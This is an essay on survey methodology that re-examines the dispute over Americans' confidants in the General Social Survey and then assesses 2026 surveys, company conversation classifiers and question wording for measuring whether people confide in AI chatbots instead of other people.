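Except among the restless respondents, the last column varies much less than the isolation recorded in 1985. An error that affects people more or less regardless of their circumstances would produce this pattern, because it would set a minimum share of zeros in every group. It is harder to think of a social change that would do the same. In 2004, 18 percent of the 88 respondents who were married, friendly and had a postgraduate degree named nobody, compared with none of the 102 such respondents in the 1980s surveys. Nearly all the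 zeros in a group like this are probably false, so their share is a rough estimate of the error rate.

McPherson and colleagues objected that some of these groups are tiny. The fifteenfold rise among postgraduates comes from a difference of 22 people. They are right that the ratio is unreliable, since one more zero in 1985 would have halved it. But 23 zeros among 142 people are too many to be chance if the true rate is about 1 percent, and the objection doesn't apply to married people, who are a large share of the sample.

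They also warned against assuming that married people confide in each other. All four scholars in the exchange were in academic couples who worked in the same department, and might well find it hard to imagine leaving out a spouse. Yet in every survey, about a quarter of the married people who named anyone left out their spouse, which is a reason for caution before calling an answer implausible. But a married respondent who named no one left out everybody else as well. Among those who named someone, the proportion leaving out a spouse was no higher in 2004, so the interview evidently didn't discourage people from naming spouses in particular, and whatever went wrong affected the whole answer.

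### Checks against other questions

Fischer's best comparison was a 2002 GSS question on which only about 5 percent of respondents said they had no friend or relative close enough to discuss personal problems with, but those respondents were not the people asked the important matters question in 2004. In 2004, 938 respondents answered both the important matters question and the first half of the 2002 question, which asked how many friends and relatives they kept in contact with at least once a year. Of the 225 who named no confidants, 80 percent reported at least three such contacts, and the median was 10. Using the 2002 proportions, Fischer estimated that only about 12 percent of the 225 would have said they had nobody that close.

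Some of the other 88 percent may not have confided in anyone for six months, and the contact numbers are rough. McPherson and colleagues point out that the numbers cluster at 10, 20 and 50, and that the question came in a long set about the internet, which could have brought online contacts to mind. Still, a great many friendships would have to have gone six months without any confiding to explain the whole discrepancy.

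Answers to other GSS questions changed less than answers to the important matters question. The share of people who would turn to no one if they felt down or depressed rose from 2 percent in 1986 to 4 percent in 2002. The share with nobody to lend them a large sum rose from 4 to 12 percent. Fischer mentions this in a footnote as part of "the same slight trend", but a tripling isn't slight. The increase may have more to do with money than with friendship.

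Fischer also cited a survey by Cornwell, Laumann and Schumm in which Americans aged 57 to 85 named 3.6 confidants on average, compared with 2.1 for people of the same ages in the 2004 GSS. The survey of older adults should have produced longer lists because it asked about twelve months instead of six and opened with the question, but a gap of 1.5 names is large. The average didn't fall in later rounds. *Social disadvantage, context and network dynamics in later life* reports 3.65 in the first round and 3.92 five years later, and Compernolle and Goldman (2024), in *Boundaries, Structure, and Turnover*, found averages of three to four in this survey and another panel survey. This is mildly reassuring for panel studies, because respondents in later rounds already knew that naming people leads to follow-up questions, though the people who stay in a panel may be unusually sociable.

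McPherson's 2006 re-interviews come closest to a direct check because the same people answered the same question again. They produced longer lists, which were discounted partly because of the switch to the telephone. But 22 percent of the 2004 interviews were also conducted at least partly by telephone, and Fischer found no difference between those respondents and the others in the share naming nobody. The telephone respondents were harder to reach, so this comparison doesn't isolate the telephone's effect. A more serious weakness of the re-interviews is that only 57 percent of the original sample took part, two years later.

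One of Fischer's checks was almost certain to support him. He used the 1985 data to predict network size from demographic characteristics and from how often people saw friends, relatives and neighbours. When he put the 2004 averages into the same equation, he got 3.2 confidants, compared with about 2.0 in the actual data. McPherson and colleagues found that the questions about socialising added almost nothing to the prediction. Using the equation therefore meant assuming that a person of a given age, education and so on had as many confidants in 2004 as in 1985, which was the point in dispute.

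### Turning a fifth of the answers into zeros

Fischer ran a simple simulation to see whether an error alone could produce the 2004 results. He took the 1985 distribution and moved 20 percent of the people in each of the other rows to the row for nobody. The share naming three people, for instance, fell from 21.0 to 16.8 percent, and the share naming nobody rose from 8.9 to 27.1 percent. These figures are unweighted, and the means count "six or more" as six.

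| Confidants named | 1985 | Simulated 2004 | Actual 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 27.1% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 12.3% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 16.8% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 19.2% | 15.4% | 6.7% |
| 6 or more | 5.5% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Mean, everyone | 2.98 | 2.39 | 2.04 |
| Mean, those who named anyone | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.72 |

The simulation accounts for the zeros and for well over half of the fall in the overall mean. It also helps explain why education and marriage predicted isolation less well in 2004 than before, since false zeros scattered across all groups dilute the differences between them. In 1985, college graduates' odds of naming nobody were 0.17 times those of other people. This ratio rises to 0.70 in the simulation, but it was 0.44 in the actual 2004 data. The gap between graduates and other people is therefore narrower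 in the simulation than in the real survey, which suggests that graduates were less prone to false zeros.

The simulation fails to match the last row of the table, although Fischer called the overall fit "close enough". Random false zeros remove the same proportion of long and short lists, so they can't explain why the average length of the remaining lists fell from 3.27 to 2.72. The simulation also lowers every share below the first row, but the shares naming one person and two people grew.

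Even if the false zeros weren't random, they can't fully explain why the remaining lists were shorter in 2004. People with many confidants had the most follow-up questions to avoid, and if they were the ones who said "nobody", the average among everyone else would fall. But suppose every false zero came from the longest lists of 1985, enough of them to raise the share of zeros to 25 percent. That average would still be 2.83, so something besides false zeros must have shortened the lists. Fischer suggested in passing that the questions about organisations might have done it, but did not look into it.

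### A model with two kinds of zero

McPherson and colleagues answered with a zero-inflated Poisson model. Such models assume that some zeros come from the same process as the other counts and the rest from a separate process that produces only zeros, as *Should zeros count?* (2024) explains in applying them to star clusters. In the GSS, an ordinary zero would represent someone who happens to have no confidants at the time, and an excess zero would represent someone recorded as having none for another reason, such as fatigue or a coding error.

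The Poisson distribution is the usual starting point for counts of events that happen independently at a steady rate. McPherson and colleagues chose it because they think people gain confidants from a huge pool of possible partners but can lose only the few they already have. If someone gains one confidant a year on average and keeps each for an average of three years, they will have three on average, and the number at any moment will follow a Poisson distribution. About 5 percent of the time they will have none.

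Let λ be the average of this process and *q* the probability of an excess zero. The model is then

P(0) = q + (1 − q)e<sup>−λ</sup>

P(k) = (1 − q)e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>k</sup>/k!  for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

With λ = 2.5 and *q* = 0.2, for example, 20 of every 100 respondents are excess zeros. Of the other 80, a fraction e<sup>−2.5</sup>, or 8.2 percent, have no confidants, which adds between six and seven ordinary zeros. The model can't identify which respondents are excess zeros. It uses the lengths of the other lists to estimate how many ordinary zeros to expect and treats the surplus as excess.

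Both λ and *q* can differ between people. In the fitted model, the odds of an excess zero were about eight times as high in 2004 as in 1985, other things being equal. The odds were also seven times as high for restless respondents as for friendly ones, and 3.5 times as high for black respondents as for white ones, so the errors were not random, although Fischer's simulation assumed they were. After accounting for these differences in excess zeros, average network size was still about a quarter lower in 2004 than in 1985.

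The model put the number of excess zeros at 42 in 1985 and 208 in 2004. Subtracting them gives the following:

| | 1985 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded zeros | 136 | 356 |
| Estimated excess zeros (95% interval) | 42 (17 to 76) | 208 (171 to 244) |
| Remaining zeros | 94 | 148 |
| Remaining zeros as a share of respondents | 6% | 10% |

The article prints 92 instead of 94 for 1985, but both round to 6 percent and imply a rise of about 70 percent.

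Fischer's best guess for 2004 was "somewhere under 10 percent", so the two sides nearly agreed on how many Americans lacked a confidant that year. They disagreed mostly about 1985. Fischer accepted that year's zeros as they stood, at 8.9 percent, while McPherson and colleagues removed nearly a third of them. McPherson and colleagues had good reason to treat both years alike, but without the 1985 correction, the model's estimate for 2004 would be a rise of only about one sixth.

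The intervals are also wide. If the number of excess zeros was at the low end of its interval in 1985 and the high end in 2004, the share left after removing them was 7.8 percent in both years. Both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions, but the intervals are calculated as if the Poisson assumption were true.

### Do counts of confidants follow a Poisson distribution?

We can check this against the raw counts in the documentation for the General Social Survey's *numgiven*, the variable that records how many people each respondent named. The "Poisson" columns below show the predictions of the simplest version of the model, which uses the same λ for everyone and sets it to match the average length of the lists in each year. The predicted zeros are the ordinary zeros that should accompany those lists.

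| Confidants named | 1985, actual | 1985, Poisson | 2004, actual | 2004, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 136 | 64 | 356 | 96 |
| 1 | 228 | 200 | 281 | 239 |
| 2 | 235 | 312 | 263 | 299 |
| 3 | 321 | 326 | 232 | 249 |
| 4 | 233 | 255 | 128 | 156 |
| 5 | 294 | 160 | 96 | 78 |
| 6 or more | 84 | 142 | 70 | 49 |

The model fits the 2004 data passably but the 1985 data poorly, mainly because 294 people named exactly five confidants and the model predicts 160. Interviewers could stop asking for more names once they had five. In 1987, when they could stop at three, 849 of 1,800 respondents named exactly three. The length of a list therefore depends partly on the interviewer's instructions, which are not part of a theory of how people gain and lose confidants. Letting λ vary with characteristics such as age and education, as McPherson and colleagues did, spreads out the predicted counts.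 This would improve the fit for 2004 but would not produce a spike at five.

It does change the number of ordinary zeros, though. The simple version gives 64 and 96 of them, and the full model, which also weights the data, gives 94 and 148. Both versions show a rise of 60 or 70 percent, but the rise comes mostly from shorter lists, which lower λ and so increase the number of ordinary zeros, rather than from the zeros themselves. If people gave shorter lists in 2004 because they were tired, the model would show more isolation even if nobody had become isolated.

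*Zero-Truncated Modelling in a Meta-Analysis on Suicide Data after Bariatric Surgery* (2023) estimates how many studies with no suicides are missing from the published record. The estimate is valid only if the model that fits the positive counts also holds at zero. There is some evidence that this condition fails for counts of confidants. In the version of the 2010 experiment that resembled 1985, people who named anyone gave about 2.6 names on average. A Poisson model would then predict that about 9 percent have no confidants, but Marsden and colleagues report about 5 percent. For 1987 the model would predict nearly 9 percent and the survey found 5.4 percent, although the pile-up of answers at three names makes that year a weaker test.

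It makes sense that fewer people would have no confidant than a Poisson model predicts. Someone who has just lost their only confidant has more reason than most to find another, and many people live with someone they can confide in. If Poisson models do overstate how many people have nobody, some of the 10 percent of respondents whom McPherson and colleagues still counted as isolated in 2004 were probably false zeros too. McPherson and colleagues also mention the opposite risk, that some excess zeros may be real, for example if a small group of people never confide in anyone.

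These models can be fragile. *Estimating the Partially Linear Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression Model* (Llop, Bergesio and Yao, 2026) describes the usual way of fitting one variant as highly sensitive to outliers and slight departures from its assumptions. *ZIO* (2026) used simulations with 25 variables whose counts were more spread out than a Poisson distribution allows. A model that permitted the extra spread found 88 percent of the real links among the variables, compared with 72 percent for a zero-inflated Poisson model. McPherson and colleagues did check for extra spread and found that the Poisson version fitted better once they had adjusted for respondents' characteristics. That check would not have picked up a spike at five or a shortage of zeros.

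Their conclusion about average network size is better supported, because the shorter lists are visible in the raw data without a model. But the share of respondents naming exactly five people fell by about two thirds between 1985 and 2004, while the share naming six or more hardly changed. If everyone's network had shrunk, the longest lists should have become rarer too. Perhaps interviewers in 1985 kept asking until they had five names and those in 2004 gave up sooner. McPherson and colleagues had written in 2006 that training and probing were very similar in the two surveys, but interviewers do not all probe alike. Weaker probing could also explain why lists were short in both versions of the 2010 experiment.

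### Refusals recorded as zeros

NORC recorded 41 refusals as zeros, and these are the only faulty zeros in the dispute that anyone has identified individually. The 1985 data separated refusals from zeros. In *A Note on Missing Network Data in the General Social Survey*, Burt (1985) counted three people who did not answer and 136 who named nobody.

Before the correction, the 2004 file listed only five people as not answering the network question, so refusal looked as rare as it had been in 1985 and nobody had reason to investigate. The true number was 46; the other 41 had been wrongly recorded as zeros. According to McPherson and colleagues, the number of questions a person had left unanswered just before the network question strongly predicted whether they were among the 41. Checking the interview records of people recorded as zeros who had the most unanswered questions might have exposed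 the error years earlier.

People who were never asked the question also need their own code. Marsden and colleagues put non-response to the name generator in 2004 at between 1 and 2 percent. Dividing the 46 non-responses by all 2,812 people in that year's survey gives 1.6 percent, but 1,340 of those people were never asked the question. Among those who were, the rate was 3.1 percent.

In a study of AI advisors, refusals could create a false difference between users and non-users. Suppose 10 percent of each group really have no confidants, but 6 percent of users refuse to name anyone, compared with 1 percent of non-users. Users might refuse more often because they have just answered intrusive questions about their chatbot. If the software stores refusals as zeros, 15.4 percent of users and 10.9 percent of non-users will appear to have no confidants.

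### Checks for a study of AI advisors

A team can start most of these checks in the first weeks of fieldwork, while there is still time to mend the questionnaire:

- Before seeing any data, choose groups that should have almost no zeros, such as people who live with a partner and see friends every week, and compare AI users with non-users within them. Many zeros among both point to a general fault. Many among users only could mean a faulty questionnaire or real displacement, so the team would need the next two checks to tell which. Each group should have at least a couple of hundred people, since a recorded 10 percent among 200 is compatible with anything from about 6 to 15 percent.
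- Ask a second question about the same thing in another part of the interview, with no follow-up questions attached: for instance, whether there is anyone the respondent could talk to about a personal problem. Some people will say yes after naming nobody because they have had nothing to discuss. If such contradictions are much more common among AI users, the team should not treat the difference in zeros as a difference in isolation.
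- Within a few weeks, re-interview random samples of the people who named nobody and of those who named someone. Going back only to people with zeros would be misleading, because answers vary from one interview to the next and a zero can only go up.
- Report the share naming nobody separately from the average among everyone else, and publish the full distribution. If AI users and non-users who name anyone give equally long lists, any gap in the overall average comes from the zeros. This still wouldn't prove the zeros false, since a person who loses their only confidant also moves from one to none.
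- Give separate codes to people who said they had nobody, had nothing to discuss, refused, didn't know or never received the question. On a web page, a respondent with no confidants should have to tick a box marked "nobody", because empty name boxes could equally mean that the person skipped the question.

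## What current surveys and company records show about confiding in AI

Surveys published in 2026 put the share of people who confide in AI at between 4 and 68 percent. Most of that range comes from differences in the questions and in the people who answered them. None of the surveys measured whether AI displaces human confidants.

In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether they use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, then asked those who do whether they "ever" use one for various purposes. In May, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran a survey through the polling firm YouGov, with questions that Washington Post journalists helped write. The survey counted anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: entertainment, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, companionship when lonely, discussing feelings,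 role-play and romantic chat.

Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital ran an online survey of young people in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports the main results, and *Исследование* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper article, gives the exact sample size. In Britain, the pollster Opinium surveyed adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (Christian Daily International, 2026) reports figures from that survey.

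| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever uses chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% of adults, 20% of chatbot users |
| Pew Research Center | The same | Ever uses chatbots "for companionship" | 4% of adults, 8% of chatbot users |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | 4,031 US adults who use the internet, May 2026 | Any of the seven purposes, past six months | 27% |
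| Imagining the Digital Future Center | The same | Advice on personal matters, past six months | About 10% (38% of the 27%) |
| Gallup, via Gault | 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Has asked AI for advice | 68% |
| Gallup, via Gault | The same | Has used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Social Market Foundation, via Christian Daily International | 2,000 British adults, released October 2026 | Uses chatbots for personal guidance | 21% (42% of Generation Z) |

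### Why the figures differ so much

The two American surveys' figures, 10 and 27 percent, differ partly because the larger one includes people who used AI only for fun. Entertainment was the most common of the seven purposes, chosen by 66 percent of those who qualified. Among those of them who use chatbots only a few times a year, the shares for the other six purposes add up to 56 percent. At most 56 percent of that group could therefore have chosen any of the six, so at least two in five must have qualified through entertainment alone.

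Counting only advice on personal matters lowers the Elon figure to about 10 percent of internet users. That it matches Pew's figure is partly luck, because Pew's item also covers emotional support. A fairer comparison is with everyone in the Elon group who ticked either personal advice (38 percent) or discussing feelings (32 percent). Depending on how many ticked both, that is between 10 and 19 percent of internet users. The surveys are close on companionship. In the Elon group, 20 percent had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5 percent of internet users, compared with 4 percent of adults in Pew's survey.

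Small changes in wording matter even when the same people answer. The Elon survey asked its 1,000 qualifying respondents about loneliness in three ways:

| Question | Share of the 1,000 | Share of internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked loneliness in a list of uses in the past six months | 20% | 5% |
| Has used AI when feeling lonely or depressed | 23% | 6% |
| Agrees that "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone" | 38% | 10% |

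The last version probably gets the most support because it has no time limit and asks people to agree with a statement, which many survey respondents do readily. A journalist could report any of the three results as the share of Americans who use AI for loneliness.

Something similar happened with friendship. Near the start of the questionnaire, 17 percent chose the statement that AI had become "somewhat like a friend or confidante". More than fifty questions later, 31 percent said they considered AI a friend. The later question's simpler wording may explain the increase, but by then respondents had also spent a long time thinking about their feelings towards a chatbot.

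The term "companion app" causes even more confusion. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35 percent of American adults have used one. Excluding the 10 percent who did so only once leaves 25 percent, which is six times Pew's figure for companionship. Only 3 percent of Pew's respondents use Character.ai, one of the best-known apps of this kind, so many of Verasight's respondents were probably thinking of ChatGPT or another general chatbot. The two organizations also recruit their panels differently, but that difference would have to be enormous to produce a gap this large.

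The recall periods also differ. Pew's wording, "do you ever use," refers to current use, however rare, so someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 would probably say no. The Elon question covers the past six months, the same period as the important matters question, so a single conversation in January would still count in May.

Gallup's 68 percent is high partly because the respondents were young. In Britain, the share of adults using AI for personal guidance was also twice as high in Generation Z as overall. The figure is high too because "advice" covers much besides personal troubles, including which laptop to buy. Among Pew's chatbot users, 42 percent get medical advice and 40 percent get diet and fitness information, but only 20 percent use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The average across 16 countries also hides large differences. About 20 percent of young people in the United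 States, Canada and Britain use AI daily, compared with almost 40 percent in Brazil.

The same finding can look larger or smaller depending on the base of the percentage. Pew's 10 percent of adults and 20 percent of chatbot users are the same people. In a British survey of about 2,000 adults, the Oxford Internet Institute found that a quarter of regular users of large language models look to them for meaningful conversation. The share of the population this represents depends on how many adults are regular users.

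Surveys that ask reasonably similar questions get broadly similar results. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, based on a 2025 survey, found that 18 percent of people in Britain had used AI for advice on personal problems. The Social Market Foundation's figure a year later was 21 percent, but the wording differed, so the three-point gap is weak evidence of growth. In the United States, a reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a fifth of adults use AI for emotional support or personal advice.

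### Use, preference and replacement

All the figures in the first table measure use. Some of the surveys also asked whether people prefer AI or humans, and journalists can easily mistake the answers for evidence of displacement.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked its 1,000 respondents whether they would rather have a conversation with AI or with friends or family. Fifty-nine percent preferred friends or family, 11 percent preferred AI, and 27 percent valued both similarly. Only people who had already used AI for one of the seven purposes answered, so the 11 percent amount to about 3 percent of adult internet users. But displacement doesn't require people to prefer AI. A man may much prefer talking to his brother and still use a chatbot most nights because his brother is asleep.

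The Social Market Foundation reported that 54 percent of people who use AI for personal advice found it more helpful than their family and friends, while 30 percent found the two equally helpful. The 54 percent are about 11 percent of British adults. People who still use AI for advice are the most likely to be satisfied with it, because anyone who got poor advice has probably stopped asking. Finding a chatbot more helpful also doesn't mean talking to family and friends less, since someone might ask both every time and think the chatbot gives better answers.

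Questions about replacement are rarer. Nine percent of the people in the Ipsos survey had used AI as a substitute for counselling, according to NCPS, a British professional body for counsellors. That figure could include people who had never been able to afford a counsellor, so it doesn't show how many replaced a human counsellor with AI.

*One in six Brits have chosen an AI chatbot over a friend* (Ingham, 2026) reports a poll for the card retailer thortful, in which one in six British adults said they had picked a chatbot's advice over a friend's. They may have asked the chatbot instead of the friend, or they may have asked both and followed the chatbot's advice, in which case they still talked to the friend. Thortful also benefits from publicity about neglected friendships, so the poll is weak evidence even of how often people choose AI.

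Pew came closer to examining consequences when it asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt their relationships. The most common answer was neither. This is mildly reassuring, but users could easily miss a gradual loss of contact with other people.

Other people's opinions about how chatbots affect users are even less informative. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 39 percent of American adults said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19 percent said they do more to help. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, 49 percent said they do more to hurt. These opinions about users in general could be right or wrong regardless of what is happening to users' friendships.

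### Loneliness among AI users

Gallup's survey found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, and that those with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. Gallup's researchers cautioned that the patterns "do not establish whether AI companionship supplements or substitutes for human relationships", as Gault reports. They added that loneliness might lead people to AI, AI might affect their social lives, or something else might explain both.

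The Imagining the Digital Future Center found a similar pattern among its 1,000 respondents. Of those it classed as having low sociability, 29 percent had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15 percent of the most sociable. Yet the least sociable were no more likely to use chatbots daily (32 percent, compared with 34 percent). If chatbots were drawing people away from company, one might expect the least sociable to use them most. But the daily figure covers every kind of use, including work, and sociable people may also have jobs that involve a lot of AI.

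This survey asked respondents how many close relationships they had, so it could have come closer to measuring displacement. But YouGov put the question only to the 1,000 people who had used AI for one of the seven purposes. It had already screened out the other 3,031, which left no comparison group of people who don't use AI this way. The question was also the 75th of 80 and followed a very long run of questions about AI. Asking it first, and of all 4,031 people, would have added perhaps half a minute to each screening interview and produced one of the larger comparisons of its kind, though it still wouldn't have shown cause and effect.

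News reports have gone well beyond what the survey found. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's news release (2026) said that 27 percent of internet users have "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, but that figure would have counted someone who had only asked a chatbot for a few jokes. *Social isolation to rise via use of AI companions*, from the local radio station WDBO, went further and described the 27 percent as using AI in this way, "leading to increased social isolation". The survey had only asked respondents to predict how AI would change society, and a majority expected more isolation and loneliness. The press dropped the qualifications from the 2006 finding about confidants in much the same way.

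### How companies classify conversations

Company records avoid some of these problems because they show what people typed, regardless of what they remember or are willing to admit. Newsday, which carried the Washington Post's story about the Elon survey, also gives figures from two AI companies. OpenAI's "self-expression" category, which includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, made up 9 percent of ChatGPT messages in June 2026, more than double its share in August 2024. In a study released in April 2026, Anthropic examined a million conversations with its chatbot Claude and classed about 6 percent as seeking "personal guidance".

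Staff can't read a million conversations, so companies generally use a language model to sort them. The model receives a message or a whole conversation, along with a list of defined categories, and picks the category that fits best. People label a smaller sample by hand to check how often the model chooses correctly. The company then counts the model's labels and publishes the totals.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can distort the share of a rare category. Let *p* be the true share of personal conversations, *s* the share of these that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of all other conversations that it wrongly labels as personal. The recorded share is then

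r = sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose that 5 percent of conversations are really personal, and that the classifier catches 80 percent of them and mislabels only 2 percent of the rest. The recorded share is 0.8 × 5 + 0.02 × 95 = 5.9 percent. That is close to the truth, but almost a third of the conversations labelled personal are really about something else. If a new version of the classifier mislabelled 4 percent of the rest, the recorded share would jump to 7.8 percent without anyone behaving differently. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company that reports a trend should run the same classifier on old and new conversations. It should also publish *s* and *f*, because the true share can then be recovered as

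p = (r − f) / (s − f).

A company also has to decide how to classify mixed conversations. In the example from Shi and colleagues, someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. The venting may count as self-expression if the company labels each message, but the whole exchange may count as help with writing if it gives each conversation a single label. Labelling whole conversations could therefore miss much of the confiding that begins during ordinary tasks.

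The definitions matter as much as the errors. Most of the people who asked Claude for personal guidance wanted help with health or careers. Only about 12 percent of that 6 percent wanted relationship advice, which is about 0.7 percent of the total, or 7,000 of the million conversations. OpenAI's category includes casual chat, much of which nobody would call confiding. The 9 percent figure for ChatGPT and the 6 percent figure for Claude are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of messages, the second comes from a study of conversations, and the two categories have different boundaries.

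### Shares of messages and shares of people

OpenAI's 9 percent is a share of messages and Pew's 10 percent is a share of people, so their closeness is a coincidence. Consider two services, each with 100 users who send 1,000 messages in total. If 90 users of the first service send one personal message each, and two users of the second send 45 each, both companies would report that 9 percent of messages were personal, although 90 percent of users had confided on the first service and only 2 percent on the second. Displacement is much more plausible for the two heavy users than for any of the 90.

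Newsday describes Anthropic's 6 percent as a share of users. A share of users would equal a share of conversations only if each user contributed one conversation to the study, or if people who seek guidance have as many conversations as everyone else. Someone who uses Claude for work all day and asks about a divorce once a month would count as a guidance seeker in a survey but add very little to the share of conversations that seek guidance.

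A category's share of messages can also change because other uses of the service grow or shrink. While self-expression's share more than doubled, non-work use grew from about half of all ChatGPT messages to 70 percent. If all self-expression counts as non-work, it rose from less than 9 percent of non-work messages to about 13 percent. So some of the growth reflects a general shift away from work, but non-work messages also became more personal. The figures don't show whether existing users were confiding more or new users were more inclined to confide. A company could find out by following the same accounts over time.

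No company sees everything that one person does, either. Forty-seven percent of the Elon respondents regularly use two or more chatbots or AI personalities. Someone who drafts reports with Copilot and talks about their marriage with ChatGPT would look like a different person in each company's records. Claude's records are a particularly poor guide to the public, since only 3 percent of those respondents used Claude most, compared with 54 percent for ChatGPT.

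### The conversation that isn't in the log

A chat log records what someone told the AI, but displacement depends on what that person would otherwise have told somebody else. Written answers published from a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) show how much this varies. One respondent usually bottles up feelings but sometimes opens up to AI, and would probably have told no one otherwise. Another brings the AI feelings "that can't wait for my therapist", which suggests that the therapist hears about them later. A third runs through family situations with AI to stay calm when responding to relatives, and may have better conversations with them as a result.

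A classifier could give the same label to all three and to someone who used to phone a sister about such things but has stopped. That user might mention the sister, but most people have no reason to tell a chatbot whom they are not calling. Even when someone writes that they don't want to bother a friend, the message gives a reason for not confiding in the friend but doesn't show that they would have done so if the chatbot had been unavailable.

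The same written answers give reason not to read too much into the 39 percent who tell AI things they wouldn't tell other people. Some of those things are very serious, including abuse, miscarriages and suicidal thoughts, while others are recipes, the weight of fertiliser for growing peppers, and how to hide from a landlord that someone flushed wipes down the toilet. The answers come only from people who chose to elaborate, and several others bluntly refused, which hints that surveys may also under-report what people confide to AI.

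Logs would be much more useful if researchers could combine them with information about users' human relationships. With participants' consent, a team could compare the dates and topics of their AI consultations with what they report, every few weeks, about conversations with other people. This would combine a count of AI consultations that doesn't depend on memory with a record of human conversations that the company can't see. The published surveys and company figures show that confiding in AI is common, especially among the young, but they don't provide an estimate of how many conversations with other people, or which friendships, it has replaced.

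## Wording questions that count people and AI systems together

A survey has to record both human and AI confidants to show that someone now tells a chatbot what they used to tell a friend. The important matters question doesn't, because it asks for "people" and for their first names or initials. Most respondents will therefore leave out AI advisors, however much they confide in them, though a few will probably include them. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey wrote that "it's not a relationship", but another trusted AI "because he's completely aware of who I am" and might well name a chatbot when asked about people.

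Researchers would not see the mistake in the data, because Claude is also a man's name and many users of companion apps choose a human name for their AI. If 3 percent of respondents each added one AI to their list, average network size would be only 0.03 too high. But the error would be concentrated among heavy users of AI. If a quarter of them each added a chatbot, the results would not show a real loss among them averaging 0.25 confidants per person. Someone with no human confidants who listed a Replika chatbot would be counted as having one confidant.

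No published study appears to have let respondents name an AI in answer to a name generator, although Perry, Roth and Small, in *Personal Networks and Egocentric Analysis*, call the name generator the most important instrument for collecting data on personal networks. The closest example is an item in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a study of Character.AI users in Nature Human Behaviour. It asked how many chatbots they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. The average score was 2.89, on a scale where 2 stood for one chatbot and 3 for two. Because the item asked only for a number, respondents didn't have to list chatbots and people together.

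*Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to ask about both people and AI systems. In power-dependence theory, a person depends more on a source of support when their network offers fewer alternatives. If two people confide in a chatbot every night, but one has four friends to call and the other has none, the second may depend on it much more. To apply the theory, a researcher has to know which people and which AI systems could meet the same need.

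### What to call the AI and what to count

The term "companion app" confuses people, and asking only about such apps would miss much of the relevant use. *Digital Companionship* found that people use general chatbots and companion apps in overlapping ways, with some confiding in ChatGPT and others using Replika to help them write. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) showed respondents examples of products and then used the everyday term "AI chatbot" throughout. This approach is sensible if the examples include both kinds of product.

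It also helps to describe the situation without labelling it. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a survey that asked people aged 12 to 21 about using chatbots for advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed". It found that 19.2 percent had done so, compared with 13.1 percent a year earlier. Someone who gradually began confiding in a chatbot might recognise themselves in this wording but not in "emotional support" or "mental health advice".

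The number of chatbots someone uses is a poor measure of how much they confide in AI. A Character.AI user who talks to five characters could report five chatbots, while someone who tells ChatGPT everything would report one. The number of times someone confides in AI over a fixed period is more useful, and researchers can compare it with the number of conversations that person has with people.

### Four ways to ask

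| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The important matters question, then a separate question about AI | Network size, comparable with earlier surveys | Doesn't connect AI use with any particular person or problem |
| One question open to "anyone or anything" | People and AI on one list | An AI can take a person's place on the list |
| Separate questions about advice, comfort, information and practical help | Which kinds of help come from AI | Takes a long time, and the labels can mean different things for people and AI |
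| The last real occasion, with every source in order | How people combine AI with human help | One occasion may not be typical |

The separate AI question is easy to add and leaves the older wording intact, but the two answers concern different things. If a woman names two confidants and says she asked an AI for advice on personal matters in the past six months, her answers don't show whether she asked about a problem she also discussed with both confidants or one she would never have mentioned to either.

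Asking about "anyone or anything" can make AI appear to displace human confidants when it hasn't, because people tend to stop after a few names. If every AI user stops at three, and one in three includes ChatGPT, the average number of humans they name falls from 3 to 2.67 even if nobody has lost a confidant. "Anything" also invites respondents to list God, a diary or a pet. Mentioning AI as an example would prevent some of this confusion, but it would also prompt people to name AI. Some respondents may also find it absurd, or insulting to their husband, to list him alongside a chatbot.

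The evidence better supports asking about each kind of help separately. *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China about the support they got from AI. A factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, produced four categories: emotional support, companionship, information and practical help. The largest of five groups of users, with 378 people, scored above average on all four. A question about a person's main use of AI, like the one in the study of Character.AI users, would put each of these people in a single category and miss their other uses.

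Separate questions can also detect losses that the "important matters" question would miss. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) mentions young people who got homework help from AI instead of contacting classmates. Few of them would have named those classmates as people they discuss important matters with.

Apart from the length, the drawback is that "practical help" could cover both a CV rewritten by a chatbot and a lift to hospital from a neighbour. A fall in the number of people named for practical help would be hard to interpret unless the survey separated tasks that AI can do from those it can't.

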